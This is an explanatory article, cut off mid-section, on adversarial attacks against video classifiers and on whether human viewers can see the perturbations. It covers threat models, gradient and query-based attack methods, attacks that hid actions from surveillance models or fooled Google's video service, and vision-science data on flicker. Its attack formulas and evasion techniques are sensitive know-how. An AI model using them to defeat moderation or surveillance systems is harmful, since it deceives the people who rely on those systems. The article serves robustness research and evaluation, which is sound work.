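# Adversarial attacks on video classifiers and how to judge whether the changes can be seen

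## How a video classifier reads a clip and what an attack changes

A video classifier is a machine-learning model that takes in a video and returns a label for what happens in it, such as "playing violin" or "long jump". People use these models to moderate uploads, analyse sport, read medical footage and recommend things to watch. An adversarial attack deliberately alters a video so that the model returns a wrong label. Researchers who publish an attack usually also claim that a person watching the altered video would not notice the change. Anyone with access to the model can easily check the wrong label by running the model again. Whether a person would notice the change depends on human eyesight, but researchers often support that claim with measurements that involve no human viewers.

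Attacks on image classifiers came first, and most of the vocabulary still comes from that work. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, described their attack as the first on video, to their knowledge.

### From a file to a block of numbers

A video file stores its frames in compressed form, so software first decodes it into a sequence of still pictures. Each pixel in a frame has three values, for red, green and blue, and in the usual 8-bit format each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. One step on that scale is called a level.

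The model takes a clip, which is a fixed number of frames, often 16 or 32, that a sampling rule picks from the video. *ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) used 32 frames at a stride of 2, or every second frame, so one clip spans about two and a half seconds at 25 frames per second. The software then shrinks the frames, crops them to a square and rescales the values to the model's input range. The result is a block of numbers with four dimensions (frames × height × width × colours). A clip of 16 frames at 112×112 pixels holds 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 values. A clip of 32 frames at 224×224 holds 4,816,896, compared with 150,528 for a single image of that size.

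For each clip, the model computes a score for every class, and the highest score gives the clip's label. A ten-second video contains many possible clips, so the software usually averages the scores of several to label the video. The number of clips varies between papers. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) averaged the scores of ten clips with three crops each. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) by default used one clip of eight frames, taking one frame in 32, so 242 frames of a 250-frame video never reach the model.

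An attack that flips the label of one clip may not change the label of the whole video, because the other clips outweigh it. The usual formulas also describe changes to the small cropped block, whereas a viewer normally watches the full frame, so the change must be scaled back to full size before anyone can judge how it looks there.

### Three families of model

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, over its input and records how strongly each spot matches. An ordinary two-dimensional filter applied to several frames at once produces one flat map, so the network loses the order of events after the first layer. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) avoids this with C3D, whose filters cover 3×3 pixels and three frames and slide through time as well as space. C3D takes 16-frame clips at 112×112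 pixels, the size used in the calculation above. *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (Carreira and Zisserman, 2017) builds I3D from a trained image network. It repeats each of that network's filters N times along the time axis and divides the weights by N, so that a video made by repeating one still picture gives the same response as the picture gave in the original network. Carreira and Zisserman trained I3D on 64-frame clips.

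SlowFast processes a clip through two pathways. In Feichtenhofer and colleagues' example, both sample from the same 64 frames. The slow pathway takes four frames and has many channels for appearance, while the fast pathway takes 32 and has an eighth as many channels. Side connections feed the fast pathway's output into the slow one. The fast pathway accounts for about a fifth of the computation.

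Video transformers cut the clip into pieces instead of sliding filters over it. They turn each piece into a list of numbers (a token), and every layer compares tokens with one another, however far apart they are. TimeSformer (Bertasius et al.) cuts each frame into patches of 16×16 pixels and compares each patch first with those at the same position in other frames, then with those in its own frame. ViViT can use "tubelets" that are 16×16 pixels and two frames deep, so a 32-frame clip at 224×224 pixels becomes 3,136 tokens.

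A version of TimeSformer that made no comparisons across time still reached 76.9% accuracy on Kinetics-400, the most common test set, compared with 78.0% for the full design. On Something-Something v2, where different actions involve similar objects and backgrounds, the same change cut accuracy from 59.5% to 36.6%. So an attack that succeeds on Kinetics-400 may not have disturbed anything the model learned about motion.

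### The datasets

Studies of these attacks often use three datasets of human action videos. The papers that introduced the datasets call each entry a clip, but here an entry is called a video, and "clip" means the model's input. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) is the source of the counts.

| Dataset | Classes | Videos | Distinct source videos | Length |
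|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB-51 | 51 | 6,766 | 3,312 | at least 18 frames |
| UCF-101 | 101 | 13,320 | 2,500 | 7.21 seconds on average |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | 306,245 | 306,245 | about 10 seconds |

The videos in UCF-101 were cut from a much smaller number of recordings. Kay and colleagues mention seven that come from one recording of the same person brushing their hair. A test on a hundred UCF-101 videos may therefore provide fewer than a hundred independent trials. Kinetics-400 avoids this problem, but it shrinks as videos disappear from YouTube, so two teams that report results on it may not have used the same videos. Arnab and colleagues counted about 267,000 videos in 2021.

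Picture quality also affects whether an attack can be seen. Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012) stored the *UCF101* videos at 320×240 pixels with DivX compression. HMDB-51 mixes film scenes with YouTube footage, and *Co-segmentation Inspired Attention Module for Video-based Computer Vision Tasks* (2021) lists poor video quality among the dataset's difficulties. The "clean" original in many experiments is therefore a small, already degraded video, and a change that goes unnoticed in it might be visible in a sharper one.

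### The perturbation and its budget

The perturbation is the attacked video minus the original, computed pixel by pixel and frame by frame. It has the same shape as the video, with positive and negative entries. Attackers limit its size using a norm, which summarizes all the entries as a single number.

The most common rule limits only the largest change to any single value. This limit is called the budget, ε, and a typical setting is 8 levels, which papers write as 8/255. A green value of 120 can then become anything from 112 to 128. The fraction assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Some models take values from −1 to 1, where the same 8 levels equal 16/255, so "ε = 8/255" is ambiguous unless the paper gives the scale.

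Another rule, the ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. It puts no limit on any one pixel. Shifting all 602,112 values of a small clip by 8 levels can add a faint grain to every frame. Changing only a 14×14 square in one frame from black to white produces a visible flash. These two changes look very different, but they have nearly the same ℓ2 norm and therefore nearly the same PSNR, a quality score that depends on average squared error.

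An attack on video can also be limited in how many frames it alters. Wei and colleagues penalized the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the changes to each frame, which pushes the changes in whole frames to zero. On 40-frame inputs from UCF-101, they fooled the model every time by altering eight frames, 91.8% of the time with four, and 59.7% with one. Altering fewer frames required larger changes, and the mean absolute change per pixel rose from 0.07 with all 40 frames altered to 1.93 with one. The target model suited this method because it included a recurrent network, which carries information from frame to frame, so a change to an early frame also affects how the model processes later ones.

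None of these numbers measures visibility. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) describes two attacks on the same juggling video, both of which tinted whole frames. One perturbation averaged 2.97% of the pixel range, about 8 levels, and changed abruptly from frame to frame. The other averaged 7.45%, about 19 levels, and varied smoothly. The attackers judged the larger one less noticeable. That is their own opinion of one video, but it is enough to show that a smaller perturbation isn't always harder to see.

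### The iterative gradient-sign attack

Much of what follows relies on a calculation that is also used in training. During training, software computes how a small change in each of the model's weights would alter the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. With the weights held fixed, the same calculation can find the slope of the loss for each value in the clip, which shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. Together, these slopes are called the gradient, and computing it directly requires the model's weights.

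Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned this into a loop for still images, and it carries over to clips unchanged:

X₀ = X

Xₙ₊₁ = Limit( Xₙ + α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y)) )

Here X is the original clip, y its correct label, J the loss and ∇J the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, so every value moves up or down by the same step α, or stays the same where the gradient is zero. Limit moves any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255, back to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues used a step of one level, so if the gradient stays positive, the green value of 120 goes to 121, then 122, and stops at 128.

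Such small changes work because they are made to so many values at once. To a first approximation, the loss rises by the sum of each value's change times its slope. Each change has the same sign as its slope, so no term is negative, and hundreds of thousands of tiny contributions add up. With random noise of the same size, they would mostly cancel. The approximation holds only near the current point, so the loop recomputes the gradient after each step.

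In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated the same loop as a case of projected gradient descent, the name many later papers use, and started it from random points within the budget. On two sets of small images, different starting points led to very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence comes from images, but the settings have carried over to video. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 30 video classifiers, used a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps for attackers who know the model's weights.

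The loop can fail, so researchers report an attack success rate. Plinskiy and colleagues compute it as the number of successes divided by the number of videos the model labelled correctly before the attack. If a model gets 75 of 100 videos right and the attack flips 60 of those, the success rate is 80% and accuracy under attack is 15%. Some papers call nearly the same quantity the fooling ratio. A high rate is evidence about the model, not about whether anyone would see the change.

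### Three meanings of "hard to notice"

Authors use several terms for changes that are hard to see as if they were interchangeable. Kurakin and colleagues define an adversarial image as "perceptually indistinguishable" from the original, but in their abstract they describe changes that an observer "does not even notice". These are different claims, and authors often use a third in place of both.

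A change is *imperceptible* if viewers who compare the original and attacked videos can identify the altered one no better than chance, or about half the time. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer the term "indistinguishable" in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because it stresses the comparison with the original input.

A change goes *unnoticed* if a viewer who sees only the attacked video does not report that anyone changed it. This is much easier to achieve than hiding the change from a viewer who can also see the original. A slight, steady colour cast, for example, might go unreported but be obvious next to the original. The result also depends on what the experimenter asks, since people look harder when they know they are looking for tampering.

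A change is *plausible* if the viewer sees it but takes it for something ordinary, such as a logo, a caption or a colour filter. Gilmer and colleagues' nearest category is the "non-suspicious" input, which must look real to a person but need not resemble a particular original. Pony and colleagues rely partly on plausibility when they argue that viewers could mistake their flicker for changing light or a quirk of the camera, although they describe it in their abstract as sometimes "unnoticeable".

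Researchers adopted norms as stand-ins for perception and still use them that way. Mądry and colleagues chose a cap on the largest change as a natural notion of similarity between images and left better ones to future research. In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) call their attack "visually imperceptible" and compare it with rivals by mean absolute perturbation, number of queries and success rate. A small perturbation is some evidence of imperceptibility, because its size measures the distance from the original. It is weaker evidence for the other two claims, which concern whether the video looks normal to a viewer who has no original to compare it with.

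## Threat models: what the attacker knows, can change and must hide

An attacker's change may have to be imperceptible, unnoticed or merely plausible, depending on whom the attacker needs to deceive. Researchers state such assumptions in a threat model, which describes the attacker that a defence should withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For video, four questions are more useful: which wrong label the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the model, where the attacker can make the change, and who might be watching.

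### Goal, knowledge and place

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are usually harder. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) added altered frames to the end of UCF-101 videos. Against one version of I3D, their untargeted attack succeeded 99.5% of the time and their targeted attack only 27.4% of the time. An attacker may also have a narrower goal, such as hiding one kind of action from a surveillance system while all other actions keep their correct labels.

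A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker who can send queries has to estimate it. One way is to take a random pattern π with the same shape as the clip X, scale it by a small number δ, and send the model two versions of the clip, one with the pattern added and one with it subtracted. With J the loss, as before, the estimate is:

gradient ≈ average over many patterns of π · [ J(X + δπ) − J(X − δπ) ] / 2δ

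Each pattern takes two queries to test, and a clip has hundreds of thousands of values to explore. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) reduce the number of queries by taking a rough gradient from a public image model, dividing it into patches and estimating one weight per patch. Their attacker sees only the top label and its probability. A targeted attack therefore starts from a video that already has the target label and moves it step by step towards the original. It succeeded more than 93% of the time, using 34,000 to 84,000 queries on average.

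*Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021) builds the patterns for all frames by shifting, rotating and stretching a single random frame. On Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, this attack needed about 74% fewer queries than the best earlier method. A real service may still not allow that many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban someone the first time they try to upload a forbidden picture.

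An attacker can avoid querying the target by computing the change on another model and hoping it transfers. Chen, Xie and colleagues computed changes on five models and tried them on a sixth. The success rate ranged from 2.0% to 77.6%, depending on which model was left out. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a paper mainly about language models, uses the term "no-box" for an attacker with no knowledge of the target or direct access to it.

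An attacker's options also depend on where they make the change. Someone who uploads a file can alter any pixel before uploading it, although compression may remove part of the change. On a live stream, the attacker must add the change without knowing what the next frames will show. In a filmed scene, the attacker controls only what is in front of the camera, such as a flickering light. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume, often without saying so, that the attacker can edit the model's input directly.

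### The observer

Carlini and colleagues treat a limit on the size of the change as part of the attacker's capabilities, and their list does not include the observer separately. But an attacker may face several kinds of observer, and each requires different evidence.

| Observer | What the attacker must achieve | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A wrong label | The attack success rate |
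| A casual viewer | A change that goes unnoticed or looks plausible | Showing people only the attacked video |
| An inspector holding the original | An imperceptible change | Asking people to compare the two videos |
| An automatic detector | A video that the detector accepts | Running the detector |

Papers on video attacks usually state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and where the change is made, but do not specify who will view the video. Under the heading "Threat Model", Jiang and colleagues specify what queries the attacker can send to the model and how often, but they limit the change to each pixel instead of describing a viewer. Li, Aich and colleagues write that they limit the changes to make them imperceptible to humans, but a limit does not guarantee this. Neither team's definition of the attack specifies whether the viewer can compare the altered video with the original.

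Gilmer and colleagues add that whether observers notice a change depends on how much time they have. A moderator skimming hundreds of uploads could miss a change that an examiner stepping through the same video frame by frame could catch.

### Google's video service in 2017

In *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) tested Google's Cloud Video Intelligence service in April 2017 and addressed what a viewer would see. The service returned labels for a video's contents and the times of its scene changes. The researchers had no information about its models and could only submit videos and read the results.

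Google's video-labelling service always gave the same answer for the same video, which suggested that it picked frames by a fixed rule. To find the rule, the researchers made a one-minute video showing a single picture of a building, then replaced one frame in every second with a picture of a car. All the labels concerned cars when the car came first in each second, but the car had no effect on the labels in any other position. The service was evidently labelling videos from one frame per second. When the researchers inserted pictures into Google's own sample videos, the service labelled a film about animals "Audi" with 98% confidence after they added a car, and "Pasta" with 99% after they added a plate of food.

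At 25 frames per second, an inserted picture stays on screen for 40 milliseconds. Hosseini and colleagues argued that people need about 50 milliseconds to take in a picture, so at more than 20 frames per second they would not perceive what the inserted picture showed. They based this on a laboratory finding and reported no test of their own videos with viewers. Even if the figure is right, a viewer who can't tell what the picture showed may still see a flash every second. The 50-millisecond figure is also open to doubt, because their own reference list includes a 2014 study by Potter and colleagues of pictures shown in rapid succession, *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*.

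The team formally required only that viewers be able to follow the original content, though it preferred that they not notice the inserted picture. In another test, the researchers raised every pixel value in one frame of a motionless video by 10 levels, and the service reported a scene change there. They called the original and altered frames "hardly distinguishable" when comparing them as still pictures. During playback, however, the brighter frame would appear for an instant between two darker ones, and people may well find the change easier to see.

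These results describe the service as it was in 2017. The researchers proposed sampling frames at random as a countermeasure, so that an attacker could not predict which frames the service would analyze.

### Attacking a live stream

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who has intercepted a surveillance feed or planted malware in the system, and wants one kind of action to go unrecognised. The attacker knows the model, C3D, and its training data, but not what will happen in front of the camera. Because the attacker has no time to compute a new perturbation for each clip, they prepare a universal one in advance.

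They trained a network to generate a perturbation p that minimises this sum:

λ · Σ −log(1 − Q(x + p)) over clips of the action to hide + Σ −log Q(x + p) over all other clips

Here x is a clip, Q is the probability that the model gives to its correct label, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The left-hand part shrinks as the model becomes less likely to recognise the action the attack is meant to hide, and the right-hand part shrinks as the model becomes more likely to label other clips correctly. Without the right-hand part, the attack hid that action 84.01% of the time, but only 45.2% of other clips kept their correct labels.

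The attacker also doesn't know where the system cuts the stream into 16-frame clips. A pattern designed for the fifth frame of a clip may land on the ninth, where it may not work. When the researchers used a standard attack to compute perturbations for the same frame in those two positions, the results had an average correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. A 16-frame perturbation hid the action 84.49% of the time when correctly aligned, but only 68.26% of the time on average over all possible alignments. The researchers raised that average to 84% by repeating the perturbation in a loop and training it on every possible starting point.

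They then added the same image pattern to every frame, a simpler method in which alignment no longer mattered. On UCF-101, with "applying lipstick" as the action to hide, the model mislabelled 87.58% of the lipstick clips and still labelled 83.37% of the others correctly. This worked about as well as the loop, although the exact comparison is unclear because the paper swaps the loop's two averages between sections.

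The single pattern did worse on gestures that depend on motion. For "shaking hand" in the Jester dataset, it succeeded 70.92% of the time, compared with 79.03% for the loop, and only 54.83% of other gestures kept their correct labels. For "sliding hand right", which closely resembles "sliding two fingers right", it succeeded 84.64% of the time. An attack that repeats one pattern may therefore work best when the model relies mainly on appearance or when the attacked class closely resembles another.

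Li, Song and colleagues call their attack stealthy, chiefly meaning that the labels for other actions stay normal. They have in mind an operator who would become suspicious if the system suddenly reported many people doing rare things. Even by that standard the attack is not fully stealthy, because it raised errors on the other actions to roughly one clip in six. Without an attack, their model mislabelled roughly one UCF-101 clip in 26 (96.1% accuracy).

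The researchers capped the change to the picture at 10 levels and judged it "quasi-imperceptible" from sample frames, without running a viewing test. A pattern that is the same in every frame does not flicker, but still frames cannot show whether people would notice it staying in place while the scene moves behind it.

### Changes that look ordinary

Some attackers aim only for a plausible change. Besides logos and changes of visual style, researchers have tried closing messages and viewer comments.

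Chen, Xie and colleagues appended black frames with the words "thanks for watching" and altered pixels only in those frames. In their example, the classifier still labelled the video "BenchPress" after the plain message was added, but changed the label to "Surfing" when the message frames were altered. With a separate perturbation for each UCF-101 video, they fooled six models between 95.1% and 100% of the time. A single perturbation for many videos was less reliable, with success rates from 47.1% to 98.4% on UCF-101 and a rate of 2.3% against one model on HMDB-51.

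The researchers say most people would not notice anything abnormal, but they offer no viewing study. Their set-up also differs from a normal video ending. In the basic experiment, the attack altered two appended frames, which would last 80 milliseconds at 25 frames per second, far too short to read a message. The models also saw only about a second of each video. If software labelled a longer video by averaging predictions across many clips, a message at the end would appear in only the last of them.

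Unusually, Chen, Xie and colleagues also named an automatic observer, a simple detector that looks for large differences in the model's internal features between neighbouring frames. They added a penalty to keep the features of the appended frames close to those of ordinary frames, and the attack's success rate fell gradually as the penalty grew. However, they measured only the distance between features and did not run a detector.

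In *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2021) attacked video classifiers by adding comments like those that scroll across the picture on some video sites. Image-captioning software wrote the text from the first frame. A second program learned where to put four comments, and how transparent to make them, by repeatedly querying the target model. The comments covered between 4.8% and 7.5% of the picture and fooled three models 90.1% to 99.5% of the time. White squares, placed by a similar method, covered 11.5% to 16.9%.

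Random placement was enough to produce much of the effect. The researchers tried random positions, using as many attempts as the learning program had, and still fooled the models between 68.8% and 98.0% of the time.

Anyone watching would see these comments, so the attack depends entirely on whether they look plausible. Chen, Wei and colleagues write that the comments will not arouse suspicion. Their evidence is a saliency map, a software estimate of where people look first, in which a white square stood out and the comments did not. The map doesn't show what people conclude once they have read the text. The same comments would look odd on a site that doesn't normally have them, and an inspector who had the original video would spot them at once.

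### The dispute over small-change limits

Gilmer and colleagues question whether attackers need to hide their changes. They looked for a real product or service where an attack would work only if no human could tell the altered input from the original, and found no compelling example. Most of their cases involve images, but one of the clearest is about video. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted footage. The audience wants to watch the fight and will accept cropping, a wide border or a re-filmed television screen, so the attacker only has to deceive the software.

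Attackers differ in what they are free to submit. The strictest rule requires an imperceptible change. Looser rules allow any change that preserves the content, any input that looks real, any input that carries a certain message (such as an advertisement), or anything at all. Most research on defences gives attackers a randomly chosen input and a small limit on how much they can change it. Real attackers can often choose their starting input, and may pick one the model already gets wrong. The limit also rules out some changes that barely show, such as moving a picture sideways by one pixel, which is usually a large change under any of the norms used to set the limit.

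Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less visible change can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but they object to treating low visibility as a fixed requirement. They also ask whether an attacker would choose such a method when easier ones exist. That is a fair question about the surveillance attack, since an intruder who can rewrite a live feed might replay old footage instead.

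Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on the size of a change are a poor match for real threats, but they defend these limits as a test because they allow precise claims. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a model resists every change of up to 8 levels, whereas people can dispute whether a given change looks natural. Deliberate attacks also reveal weaknesses that random testing would miss. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

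They also argue that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. This follows if a realistic attacker can make those small changes as well as larger ones, but not all can. Hosseini and colleagues mention in a footnote that the Google service withstood videos made of conventional adversarial examples, even though inserting one picture per second defeated it.

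A classifier that resists small changes may still fail against larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence by Mądry and colleagues that had performed well on images of handwritten digits when no pixel could change by more than a set amount. When they altered only the background, leaving the digits readable, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, typically after six attempts. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for image classifiers, therefore treats resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

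According to the 2025 paper on language models, researchers limit perturbations both to reflect practical constraints, such as the need to remain undetected, and to compare results under the same conditions. But a benchmark that lets every attack change pixel values by up to 8 levels can rank video classifiers fairly even if viewers would spot every change.

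## What vision science says about flicker, motion and single frames

Papers on video attacks usually give the size of a perturbation in pixel levels, but vision scientists measure the visibility of changing light as contrast. Readers therefore have to convert pixel levels to contrast before they can compare a perturbation budget with what people can see.

### How researchers measure flicker

Suppose a patch of screen alternates between a brighter and a dimmer light level, L₁ and L₂. Its contrast is:

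contrast = (L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ + L₂)

A steady patch has a contrast of 0%, and a light that goes fully on and off has a contrast of 100%. In a typical experiment, viewers see a steady display and a flickering one and pick the one that flickers. The threshold is the contrast at which viewers are right 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 0.5% means a sensitivity of 200. The temporal contrast sensitivity function describes how sensitivity changes with the frequency of the flicker.

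*elaTCSF* (Cai, Bozorgian and colleagues, 2024) starts from a formula in an industry standard for displays. The formula is fitted to measurements that Hendrik de Lange made in the 1950s with a disc 2° wide, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. It gives a threshold for seeing flicker of 2.6% at 1 Hz (one cycle per second), 0.67% at 12.5 Hz and 3.7% at 30 Hz. Near 58 Hz, called the critical flicker frequency or fusion frequency, the threshold reaches 100%, so even a light going fully on and off looks steady.

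One cycle of flicker needs at least two frames, so a video at 25 frames per second can't flicker faster than 12.5 Hz. That is far below the rate at which flicker fuses into steady light, and close to the frequencies people see best. The formula also suggests why a slowly varying tint can be larger than an abrupt one and still be harder to see, as in the flickering attack on the juggling video.

Cai and colleagues extended the formula to cover screen brightness, position in the visual field and the size of the flickering area, and fitted the result to eight datasets. In dim light, sensitivity rises with the square root of the screen's brightness, and in bright light it levels off. Brighter light also raises the fusion frequency. De Lange measured fusion frequencies from 24 Hz on a very dim field (0.16 candelas per square metre, or cd/m²) to 64 Hz on a very bright one (about 1,600 cd/m²). Donner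 (2021), in *Temporal vision*, puts the rise at 10 to 30 Hz for each tenfold increase in light, depending on where in the visual field the flicker appears.

To account for area, the model adds up contributions from every part of the flickering region:

E = ∫ (contrast × local sensitivity)^3.8 dA

Here dA is a small piece of the region, and the flicker becomes visible when E reaches a fixed value. If sensitivity were the same everywhere, doubling the area would lower the threshold by about 17%. In the team's own experiment, 16 people watched flicker on a television, in areas ranging from half-degree discs to the whole screen. Sensitivity peaked at around 8 Hz for every size and was higher for larger areas.

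Researchers have argued for 120 years about whether people see flicker better from the corner of the eye. In two of the datasets that Cai and colleagues used, fusion frequency peaked 10° to 30° from the centre of gaze, but in a third it peaked at the centre. The dispute matters less for ordinary video. *Electrophysiological model of human temporal contrast sensitivity based on SSVEP* (Tsoneva, Garcia-Molina and Desain, 2023) cites evidence that central vision is better at detecting flicker from 1 to 10 Hz, and that peripheral vision is better only above 30 Hz.

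### From pixel levels to light

The light from a screen is not proportional to the pixel value. On a display with a gamma of 2.2, a common setting, it follows this rule:

light = maximum light × (pixel value / 255)^2.2

Around mid-grey (128), a pixel that alternates by ±1 level switches between 127 and 129, a contrast of about 1.7%. Alternating by ±4 levels gives 6.9%, and by ±8 levels, the full typical budget, 13.7%. If the two values swap on every frame at 25 frames per second, the pixel flickers at 12.5 Hz.

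Tsoneva and colleagues measured flicker sensitivity directly for a very large area. They lit a white wall that filled 137° of the viewer's field of view, and 52 people reported whether they saw it flicker. Sensitivity peaked at 309 at 18 Hz, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.32%. Their fitted curve gives a threshold of about 0.37% at 12.5 Hz. The table compares this with values calculated from the two formulas. The elaTCSF calculation assumes a screen with a maximum of 200 cd/m², on which mid-grey gives off 44 cd/m².

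| Flickering area | Basis | Threshold at 12.5 Hz | ±1 level, as a multiple of the threshold | ±4 levels, as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° disc | Industry formula | 0.67% | 2.6 | 10 |
| 2° disc | elaTCSF | 0.56% | 3.1 | 12 |
| 24° disc | elaTCSF | 0.20% | 9 | 34 |
| 137° wall | Tsoneva and colleagues | 0.37% | 4.6 | 19 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of three, partly because the areas, light levels and test procedures differ. Alternating by ±1 level exceeds all of them, and so does the smallest flicker an 8-bit screen can show at mid-grey, which alternates between levels 128 and 129 and has a contrast of 0.86%. Someone looking for a uniform flicker of a few levels across the whole picture can therefore see it on a plain grey screen.

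That comparison does not apply to most adversarial perturbations, because they aren't uniform. The gradient-sign attack raises some pixel values and lowers neighbouring ones. If the signs were random across a 224×224 frame, changes of 8 levels would typically shift the frame's average by only 8/224, or about 0.04 levels. This leaves a fine, changing grain, which is harder to see than uniform flicker.

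In *Perceptual Visibility Model for Temporal Contrast Changes in Periphery*, Tursun and Didyk (2022) showed four people, two of them the researchers, small flickering patterns away from the centre of gaze. The contrast needed to see the flicker rose as the patterns became finer and faster. For the finest and fastest patterns, it approached 50%, the most the display could show. Because the study tested flicker at 20 to 60 Hz in peripheral vision, its exact thresholds do not apply to a 12.5 Hz alternation viewed directly.

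How fine the grain looks depends on the size of the picture. If a 224×224 clip fills the height of a screen and the viewer sits three picture heights away, the finest pattern it can contain has about six cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of vision. For a 112×112 clip, the limit is about three. Tursun and Didyk tested patterns with 0, 4.5 and 9 cycles per degree in each direction, so grain from a small clip enlarged to full screen is towards the coarser, more visible end of their range.

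The visibility of flicker also depends on brightness and colour. Around a dark pixel value of 40, alternating by ±4 levels gives a contrast of about 22%, three times as much as at mid-grey. The threshold in elaTCSF rises too, but doesn't quite double, so a change of the same size should be easier to see in shadows, unless light reflected from the screen lowers the contrast too much. Changes in colour alone are harder to see when they are fast, so *ColorVideoVDP* (2024), a model of visible differences in video, treats colour vision as insensitive to high-frequency flicker. An attack that raises red while lowering green may therefore be harder to see, but only to the extent that overall brightness stays the same.

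### What can hide a change

Movement and detail in real videos can mask a change that would be obvious on a grey screen. The best evidence on movement comes from *Motion silencing of flicker distortions on naturalistic videos* (Choi, Cormack and Bovik, 2015). The researchers made parts of real videos flicker by switching between good and poor compression quality 3 to 7.5 times per second. Forty-three students followed a moving object with their eyes and continuously rated how visible its flicker was.

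The faster the object moved, the less flicker viewers saw. For a baseball player breaking into a run, the correlation between speed and flicker visibility was between −0.84 and −0.94. The slow, gradual movement of a tractor made very little difference to how much flicker they saw. The effect of speed was also weaker when the flicker was mild.

This resembles an illusion called motion silencing. In the original 2011 experiments, described in *Attention moderates the motion silencing effect for dynamic orientation changes* (Haase, Rich and colleagues, 2024), people noticed changes in the colour of dots less when the whole display rotated. The original explanation was mainly movement across the retina. But the students tracking fast objects still saw less flicker, even though tracking an object keeps its image nearly still on the retina, which suggests that retinal movement isn't the whole explanation.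 Choi and colleagues modelled the result as backward masking, in which later frames interfere with the perception of an earlier one.

None of these experiments used an adversarial perturbation. A running player's motion probably hides some of the noise on the player, but the noise also covers the still wall behind. Tursun and Didyk assume that whether people notice a change across a large area depends on the part where the change is most visible. Under that assumption, one fast object does little to hide a perturbation that covers the whole frame.

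In parts of the picture that don't move, fine detail such as grass can make other fine detail, including noise, harder to see. Choi and colleagues call this effect contrast masking. A clear sky doesn't hide noise in this way. The gradient-sign attack changes almost every pixel by the same step, regardless of texture.

A cut between scenes also briefly reduces viewers' sensitivity. *Temporal masking effect on dropped frames at video scene cuts* (Pastrana-Vidal, Gicquel and colleagues, 2004) cites studies that found significant masking in the first 30 to 100 milliseconds after a cut, or about one to two and a half frames at 25 frames per second. An attack confined to those frames might be harder to see, but one that alters every frame would lose this masking almost immediately.

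In a video, the frame that follows a single altered frame could mask it. *What's new in visual masking?* (Enns and Di Lollo, 2000) reviews experiments in which a brief display, clearly visible when shown alone, became invisible because something else appeared just after it. But a strong enough change can still be visible in one 40-millisecond frame. For very short flashes, the eye adds up light over time, so a flash half as long needs roughly twice the intensity to be seen.

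People may also detect a flash without recognising it. Lopes, Tavares and Mendonça (2025), in *Contrast affects stimulus detection in natural scenes*, added brief events to natural videos and found that people needed less contrast to detect an event than to perceive its shape correctly. Viewers may likewise notice the pictures inserted in the attack on Google's service without recognising them.

### What can reveal a change

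Movement can also expose a pattern that is hard to see in a still frame. The videos in *Time Blindness* (2025) hide a shape, such as an ant, in noise so strong that a single frame does not reveal it. People can make out the shape when the video plays because the noise moves consistently in one region and differently in another. *Anomalous contrast as an adaptive violation of the Talbot-Plateau law* describes the same principle in camouflage, where a figure with the same texture as its background appears once its texture moves as a unit.

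When an attack adds one fixed pattern to every frame, as the simpler attack on surveillance video does, the pattern may be easier to notice when the camera pans. The scene moves and the pattern does not, so it may look like dirt on a window. This is an inference from other kinds of moving pattern, not a measured result for adversarial ones.

Following an object with the eyes could have a similar effect. The object then stays nearly still on the retina, while a pattern fixed to the screen slides across it. Each point on the retina receives a flicker whose frequency is easy to calculate:

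frequency = cycles per degree × eye speed in degrees per second

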